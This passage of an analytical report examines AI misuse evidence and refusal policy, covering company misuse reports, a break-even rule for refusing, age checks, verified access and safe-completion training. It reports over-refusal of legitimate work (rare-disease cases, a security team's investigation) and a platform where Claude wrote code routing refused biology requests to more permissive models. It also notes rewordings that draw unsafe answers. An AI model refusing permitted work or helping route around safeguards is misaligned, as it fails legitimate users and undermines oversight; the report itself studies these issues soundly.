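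The evidence from underground forums is more clearly about crime. The team found 32 relevant listings on three forums. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a local substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. So criminals know about less-restricted models and share advice on using them. The listings don't show how many people followed the advice, how many crimes resulted, or whether the same people would have committed them anyway.

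### What the companies' misuse reports add

AI companies can follow an account for months and compare its conversations with websites, malware and social media posts, so their reports sometimes describe what happened after the model answered. For example, Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed.

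Other cases caused clear damage. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, copied login credentials belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Criminals stole data in bulk before they had AI, so the marginal harm is only what the added speed and scale made possible. Anthropic tries to judge this "uplift" from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but these are easier to observe than the number of extra victims.

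The cases cover December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says they are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so they show that serious misuse happens but can't be used to estimate how often. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The number of bans isn't a reliable measure of harm either, because a larger number could mean more misuse or better detection, and a banned account may have caused no damage.

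The number of reports of child sexual abuse material also doesn't show how many people offended or how many harmful answers a model gave. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. It may file several reports about the same user or item, and it reports uploads as well as requests to its models.

Evidence of the damage from scams often comes from the scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at once and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported on another Cambodian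 operation, which combined romance fraud with fake investments and police impersonation.

Much of ChatGPT's help with the dating scam was ordinary office work. It translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed accounts and explained how to update a website. Scammers must send only a tiny share of all translation requests, so refusing translations would fail the break-even rule by a huge margin. A company can do more against such scams by investigating users' accounts than by refusing individual requests.

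Propaganda campaigns have often had little visible effect. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centers had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In the February report, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the text, which suggests that u is small for this kind of request.

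A more recent report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), is less reassuring. It covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips. At least some of the resulting claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them. The invented journalists had nearly 100 articles published, and one of the outlets that ran them had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

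Even so, the operations closely resembled those from before AI, and OpenAI concluded that AI had only made some of the work easier. The Russian front organisation hired real researchers, who wrote much of its material themselves and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. It is hard to say how much smaller the campaign would have been without ChatGPT.

### Do refusals matter if people can go elsewhere?

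One argument for fewer restrictions is that refusals achieve little because anyone who is refused can use another model. If this is right, u in the break-even rule is close to zero.

Several cases support the argument. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that more and more of the people the company banned seemed to be using several models.

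Switching can also be automatic. Anthropic investigated a platform that secretly gave researchers access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Some of the researchers were virologists, and one project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers set it up so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

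One reply is that the less-restricted alternatives may be less capable. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but the safeguards limited the work to the company's weakest models. Of the web applications that Lin and colleagues studied, 71% also offered a censored or closed model. One sexual roleplay service reserved GPT-4 and other more powerful models for its more expensive subscriptions. These services would have less reason to offer censored or closed models if the less-restricted ones were just as good.

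Anthropic also found almost no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it reported. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period. The gap in quality also doesn't always matter. When Claude refused to help Hugging Face's security team investigate a break-in, the team did the work with an open-weight model. An attacker could presumably get useful help from the same model.

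Another reply is that even a good alternative takes effort to find and set up. A government office with hundreds of staff can easily make that effort, but someone acting on impulse may give up. The Takaichi campaign doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows whether the refusal delayed it or made it worse. The campaign got little attention, and its YouTube videos had at most four views each, though OpenAI probably didn't find everything.

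The published cases are also a biased sample, because a persistent group may end up in a company's report but a person who gives up after one refusal leaves nothing to investigate. The cases therefore probably make refusals look less effective than they are. In the public logs, most people send nothing more after a refusal, but the logs don't show which of them had a harmful aim or went to another model.

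The case for refusing is different when the possible damage is enormous. Suppose one in a million requests of some kind has a catastrophic aim, and the answer determines whether the catastrophe happens in one in a thousand of those cases. Answering a request then has a one in a billion chance of leading to a catastrophe. If a refusal wastes ten minutes of a legitimate user's time, refusing is worthwhile when the catastrophe would take more than 10 billion minutes of life. That is about 19,000 years, or roughly 475 deaths if each person loses 40 years. A pandemic could be far worse, so refusing could be right even if the answer would rarely change the outcome.

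This argument is valid, but someone can use it to justify almost any refusal by assuming large enough damage and guessing the other numbers. We can't refute the guess with a log that contains no catastrophic requests, as the calculation with a million requests showed. A refusal can also set legitimate users back by much more than ten minutes. Anthropic points out that the same biological knowledge can help someone develop a weapon or a vaccine, and delaying a vaccine could also lead to many deaths.

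Anthropic restricted a wide range of biological questions on Fable 5 because it could no longer be sure that its models were too weak to help with dangerous research. It doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. The restriction is a reasonable response to uncertainty about how much a model would help (u) when the harm (d) could be millions of deaths. The same uncertainty is a poor reason to refuse erotica or an ordinary security question, where the worst likely outcome is far less severe.

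### Harm without a malicious user

Some harms happen without anyone intending them. A user may rely on bad medical advice, become dependent on a companion, or be a child reading something meant for adults. The break-even rule still works if p is the share of users whom the answer puts at risk, and u is the chance that it causes one of them harm that would not have happened otherwise. But these users have no bad motive, so searching their messages for signs of one will not find them.

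Dependence is especially hard to recognise in logs. The most active fiction user in WildChat started almost the same scene thousands of times over several months. Such frequent use is a reason to ask whether it was a compulsion, but it could also have been an absorbing hobby, and the log doesn't show whether the person was sleeping, working or seeing friends.

Dependence also develops over many conversations, each of which may be harmless, so judging one request at a time is the wrong approach. Suddenly restricting a companion that someone is already attached to can also cause some of the damage the restriction was meant to prevent, as the reaction to Replika's removal of erotic roleplay showed.

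The main obstacle to studying harm to minors is that the logs don't reliably show users' ages. WildChat's users had no accounts, and a teenager who claimed to be an adult would count as one in OpenAI's data. A message about school doesn't show that the user is a minor, because teachers, parents and adult writers mention school too.

The share of explicit requests that come from minors matters a great deal for rules on explicit content. Suppose a provider can't tell adults from minors, and half of the minors who get an explicit answer suffer harm that a refusal would have prevented. If minors send 2% of the explicit requests, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if that harm is more than 98 times as bad as refusing one adult. If they send 20%, it only has to be more than 8 times as bad. The public logs can't show which percentage is closer to the truth, and they contain no information about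 how the minors were affected.

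## What do the findings imply for when a model should refuse?

The findings make a good case for letting models write dark fiction and, where age checks work, erotica for adults. They also suggest that providers should refuse fewer routine questions about security and biology. But demand shows only what users lose when a model refuses, so the claim that answering would be harmless needs a separate argument.

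### From demand to a rule

About 10% of WildChat's English conversations contain an explicit request. This figure shows how much is at stake in deciding whether to allow explicit content, but not whether providers should allow it. Under the break-even rule for refusals, doubling the number of requests doubles both the loss from refusing and the harm from answering, as long as the share of harmful requests stays the same.

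Low demand doesn't justify refusing, because what matters is how much each legitimate user loses. Only about 1% of WildChat prompts concern security, yet refusals delayed Hugging Face's response to a break-in. Retrying a refused request is some evidence of loss, but people can also want things that are bad for them. In one experiment, participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals.

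### The case for looser rules

Adults in most countries can buy erotic novels and violent thrillers, and a chatbot that won't write one overrides the choice of someone who is harming nobody. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appealed to this idea when he announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, citing the company's principle to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The argument is strongest for text about invented people that only the user will read.

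Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of a set of rare-disease cases, and models refused some requests from student defenders in the security competition who were trying to make their systems more secure.

Some users who are refused go elsewhere. The Next Web points out that smaller, less scrutinised companies already serve the market for AI-generated adult content. An adult who turns to one of them after a refusal still gets the erotica, but may lose protections such as crisis referrals and secure storage. UpGuard found erotic roleplay leaking from badly secured servers. Nobody has measured how many people move after a refusal, so this argument against refusing could be decisive or fairly minor.

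### The case for limits

In a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, more than 70% of American teenagers turned to AI chatbots for companionship, and half used AI companions regularly, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. A general chatbot that writes erotica for adults will get requests for it from some of these teenagers too, so it has to recognise which users are teenagers.

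Dependence weakens the argument from autonomy even for adults, because someone who chooses an erotic chat doesn't necessarily choose the attachment that may follow. OpenAI's advisers warned that such chats could foster unhealthy attachments that seriously affect mental health. The company now wants long-term research before it decides. The concern about attachment applies much more to a companion that someone talks to every night than to a single story.

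The argument from autonomy doesn't justify sexual content about a real person who hasn't agreed to it. TechSpot describes how users flooded X with images of people undressed by Grok, xAI's chatbot. Some showed minors, which no loosening of the rules would permit. Some regions banned the tool, and xAI had to change it. Sexual text about a classmate or colleague can also humiliate them. But a ban on all fiction about real people would go too far, because it would rule out satire and one WildChat user's many stories about the actor Matthew Broderick.

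The risk of severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, can justify strict limits on dangerous information, but not on erotica or horror. An erotic story about invented adults is therefore hard to object to, as long as the provider knows the user is an adult.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules allow

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". In February 2025 the company relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content, a change that Fortune (2025) reports it presented as a move away from "AI paternalism". Thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, outlines the three levels in that version:

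- Prohibited content consists only of sexual content involving minors.
- Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data.
- Sensitive content includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts.

For restricted and sensitive content, the model may also transform text that the user supplies, for example by translating it. This fits the break-even rule because the user already has the text, so a translation usually helps them do less than a new answer would. The exception doesn't cover prohibited content.

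OpenAI said it kept the first category so small to "maximize freedom for our users", as quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. Other limits still apply, and OpenAI promised a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn in a passage quoted in Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*.

ChatGPT has stayed stricter than this sounds. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that it still restricted requests for erotic content in September 2026. One user titled a complaint on OpenAI's forum *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The complaint relied partly on what ChatGPT had said about its own future rules, which ChatGPT could not know, but the confusion is understandable because it is unclear whether a chatbot without reliable age checks is an "appropriate context". If it is, these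 refusals are over-refusals, and otherwise they are correct.

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content. Better training could make ChatGPT write more of the sexual content that OpenAI's rules allow, but Claude's users would need Anthropic to change its policy.

### Separate rules for fiction

A rule for fiction lets a model describe things it would not help anyone do. This serves the many people who ask for stories, and models mostly seem to handle violent stories this way already.

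A rule for fiction fails if users can get an answer to a dangerous question just by putting it in a story. A good rule depends on what a reader could use outside the story. A thriller can show a poisoner's panic and a detective's mistake without giving the dose, and the novelist loses little because few readers would check it. The levels in OpenAI's Model Spec suit this approach because they treat dangerous information separately from erotica and gore.

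Roleplay is harder to classify because a companion is a fictional character, but the user may feel that the relationship is real. A rule based only on whether the text is fiction would not address any dependence the user develops.

### Adult modes and age checks

An adult mode unlocks restricted content for users the provider believes are over 18. It would meet most of the demand for explicit stories and roleplay, the restricted content that users request most in the logs.

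OpenAI planned to launch its version in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it in March. It still had no launch date in September. The Next Web gives several reasons. Training on sexual material made the models produce illegal scenarios too, which were hard to filter out. Some staff doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation.

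The system for estimating users' ages was also too inaccurate. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10% of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million minors, though only some of them would ask for erotica.

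Even an inaccurate age check can help a lot. Suppose minors send 100 of every 1,000 explicit requests, and half of the answers they get cause harm that a refusal would have prevented. Without a check, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if each harm is more than 18 times as bad as refusing one adult. If a check lets through 12% of the minors' requests and 90% of the adults', the model answers 12 requests from minors and 810 from adults, and refusing them all is worthwhile only if each harm is more than 135 times as bad as refusing one adult.

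This assumes the check works equally well on the minors who want erotica, who have the most reason to give a false age. If all 100 of their requests get through, the threshold drops to about 16, and the check's only effect is to turn away 90 requests from adults.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It applies automatically to anyone who gives an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot must not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. It also should not call itself a friend, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

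The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay in teen mode. But accounts registered to adults never switched to that mode during many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The content rules worked once OpenAI knew the user's age, so the weakness was in how it determined age.

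Other protections failed too. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases where it should have referred a teenager in crisis to help. More than a dozen newly linked parent accounts received no alerts after explicit messages about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This could explain the missing alerts, but it seems to have little bearing on the accounts registered to adults, which tested whether ChatGPT would recognise that the user was a child. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and also campaigns for stricter protection of children, so it has incentives both to go easy on the company and to criticise it.

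An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager could lose ordinary horror games as well as erotica, because the rules for under-18s exclude first-person violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) notes that such users can verify their age to remove the restrictions.

Requiring everyone to prove their age would keep out more minors, but adults would have to link their identity to an interest in erotica. Many adults would probably prefer a less restricted service that doesn't check age.

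### Verified access for professionals

With verified access, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer to security professionals, a provider refuses less once it has checked who the user is.

Suppose 95 defenders and 5 attackers want help with the same exploit, and 60 of the defenders and 1 of the attackers pass verification. Attackers are then fewer than 2% of the verified users, so the provider can answer more of their requests. But attackers are 4 of the 39 unverified users, or about 10%, compared with 5% of the original group. The verification programme therefore gives the provider a reason to be stricter with everyone outside it.

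Students, hobbyists and people at small firms are the most likely to be in that second group, because they may have no employer who can vouch for them. Verification also doesn't guarantee an answer, since security workers have complained of inconsistent refusals after passing it. A criminal who steals a verified account also gets the looser rules.

This tool suits work where a user's profession is relevant. It could naturally be extended to biomedical research, but not to erotica, which people read regardless of their profession.

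### Safe completion

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which are answers that help as far as safety allows, instead of flat refusals. OpenAI had previously trained models to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, but the new training is based on an assessment of the model's answer.

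The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, and each answer earns a reward:

r = h × s

The reward for an answer is h × s, where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. For example, a detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets 0.18, a general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, and a flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. The model therefore learns to give the general answer. Useful alternatives also count as help, so a refusal that offers them gets a higher reward than a flat one.

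OpenAI changed its rule on wrongdoing at the same time. The model must now withhold information that would make a harmful act materially easier. It can still give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for instance. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, it must refuse to give even information it could otherwise share.

Yuan's team tested safe completion on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts about sensitive subjects. GPT-5, which was trained with this method, gave safe answers more often than o3, an older model trained to refuse, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since GPT-5 was also a better model in other ways, the researchers trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones.

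People then compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. For the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The new training seems to have improved helpfulness much more than safety.

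The automatic scores need more caution. The safe-completion model gained more than a point in helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4. But a flat refusal always scores 1, and an answer that adds only safety education scores 2, so part of the gain comes from how the scale is defined.

Mistakes also became less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

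Safe completion works best for questions about security, biology or health, where a partial answer is often useful. It helps much less when someone wants an explicit scene, because a version that stops before the sex leaves out what they asked for.

The tone of an answer also matters, and a model can withhold a dangerous detail without lecturing the user. Li and colleagues found that recent models often softened their refusals of harmful requests by offering safer alternatives, but also tended to condemn the requests. They warn that such condemnation may make people feel ashamed, particularly on sensitive subjects.

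### Do models adjust to the user's intent?

Safe completion should produce a full answer when the purpose is clearly good and a more limited one when it is unclear. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts to test whether 20 models do this. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version.

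Grouping the prompts into sets shows how many tasks a model handles safely whatever the intent, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a model answers 300 prompts from 100 sets, leaving out the rewordings, and 30 of its answers are unsafe. Its average safety is 90%. If the unsafe answers all come from 10 sets, the model handles the other 90 tasks safely. If they come from 30 different sets, it handles only 70 safely. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 answered every prompt safely in more of the sets.

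The results for dual-use prompts are awkward for safe completion:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the requested topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

The small remainder were refusals. By these figures, about a third of all the answers were unsafe, and general answers were no safer than direct ones. A general answer can still reveal a system's weak point or explain why an attack works. Changing the task seems better than leaving out the steps. For example, a model could help users check their own system instead of finding a weakness in someone else's.

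The table doesn't prove that general answers cause the problem, because models may give them mainly to the riskiest prompts. And some answers that the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged unsafe might be acceptable under OpenAI's policy, which permits broad overviews. But four students who rated a sample of answers to dual-use prompts apparently found them more harmful than Claude did.

Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Models gave safe answers to all five wordings of a dual-use prompt in 53% of cases, unsafe answers to all five in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe answer in about 47% of cases.

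Uppaal's team then asked the models what kind of answer would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts they had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the risk but had not acted on it. Clearer rules alone probably wouldn't prevent these unsafe answers.

Models can apparently be careful without becoming much less useful. When they answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a prompt safely, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less helpful on a scale from 0 to 1. But the prompts are synthetic, and OpenAI has since brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT, so the exact rates may not describe what users see now.

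### Asking about purpose

A model can also ask why the user wants the answer. This works best when an honest user has left something out, such as the genetic cause of an unusual lab result. The user's reply can change whether the model should answer and what the best answer is.

Asking users for their purpose is a weak test of honesty. An attacker can invent a purpose as easily as a claim of permission, and can learn from the question what kind of answer the model will accept. Asking will catch careless people, but a provider shouldn't rely on it where a single wrong answer from the model could do great damage.

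Asking questions also takes time, and many users never send a second message. A model can give the safe part of the answer first and ask its question afterwards, so that users who don't reply still get some help.

### Settings chosen by the business

Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company often knows more about its users than the model's provider does. A publisher of horror games may want gore, while a school will want none. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, as thezvi explains, so a developer can adjust the model within OpenAI's limits.

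This could serve roleplay services, fiction apps and security tools without changing the rules for everyone on ChatGPT. A service built for adult fiction can also tell users what it offers and check their ages when they sign up.

However, the provider has to trust the business, and some businesses are careless or lie, like the platform that secretly gave researchers access to Claude. A provider can audit its customers and cut off those who break the rules, but some harm may happen first. The setting also doesn't show whether an individual user is trustworthy, since a dishonest employee may be using a security company's tool.

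### One request under all six tools

Someone who requests the electrical specifications for setting off a small firework charge from a distance could be preparing a display or a school project, or building a bomb. OpenAI's research summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, uses a similar example. When Yuan's team tried two wordings of such a request on o3, the model answered one in full and refused the other, although the information requested was the same.

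| Tool | What an honest user gets | What a would-be bomber gets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for fiction | Nothing extra, unless they are writing a story | A scene without the specifications, if the rule considers what a reader could use |
| Age check | A full answer for adults, none for a teenager's school project | A full answer, if they are an adult |
| Verified access | A full answer for a licensed technician, none for a hobbyist | Nothing, unless they have a verified account |
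| Safe completion | Safety standards and advice on where to find the specifications | The same |
| Asking about purpose | A full answer after another message | A full answer after a lie |
| Business settings | A full answer from a firework supplier's own assistant | The same, if they can get access to it |

GPT-5 gave a safe completion. It withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. This is a small inconvenience for a technician, because the data sheet contains the figures. But a bomber may be able to get the data sheet too, so withholding the figures may prevent very little.

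The break-even rule can show how close the decision is. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask want to hurt someone, the figures make the difference for 1 in 200 of those, and an honest user needs ten minutes to find the data sheet. Withholding the figures is then worthwhile if the average harm when they make the difference is more than about 3.8 years of lost life, which a bomb could easily exceed. If the figures make the difference for only 1 in 2,000, the threshold is 38 years, or roughly one death.

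If these guesses are right, GPT-5's answer is a reasonable default for a general chatbot, and technicians could get the rest through verified access or a supplier's own assistant. If there were no data sheet, honest users would lose far more than ten minutes, but the figures would also be more useful to a bomber.
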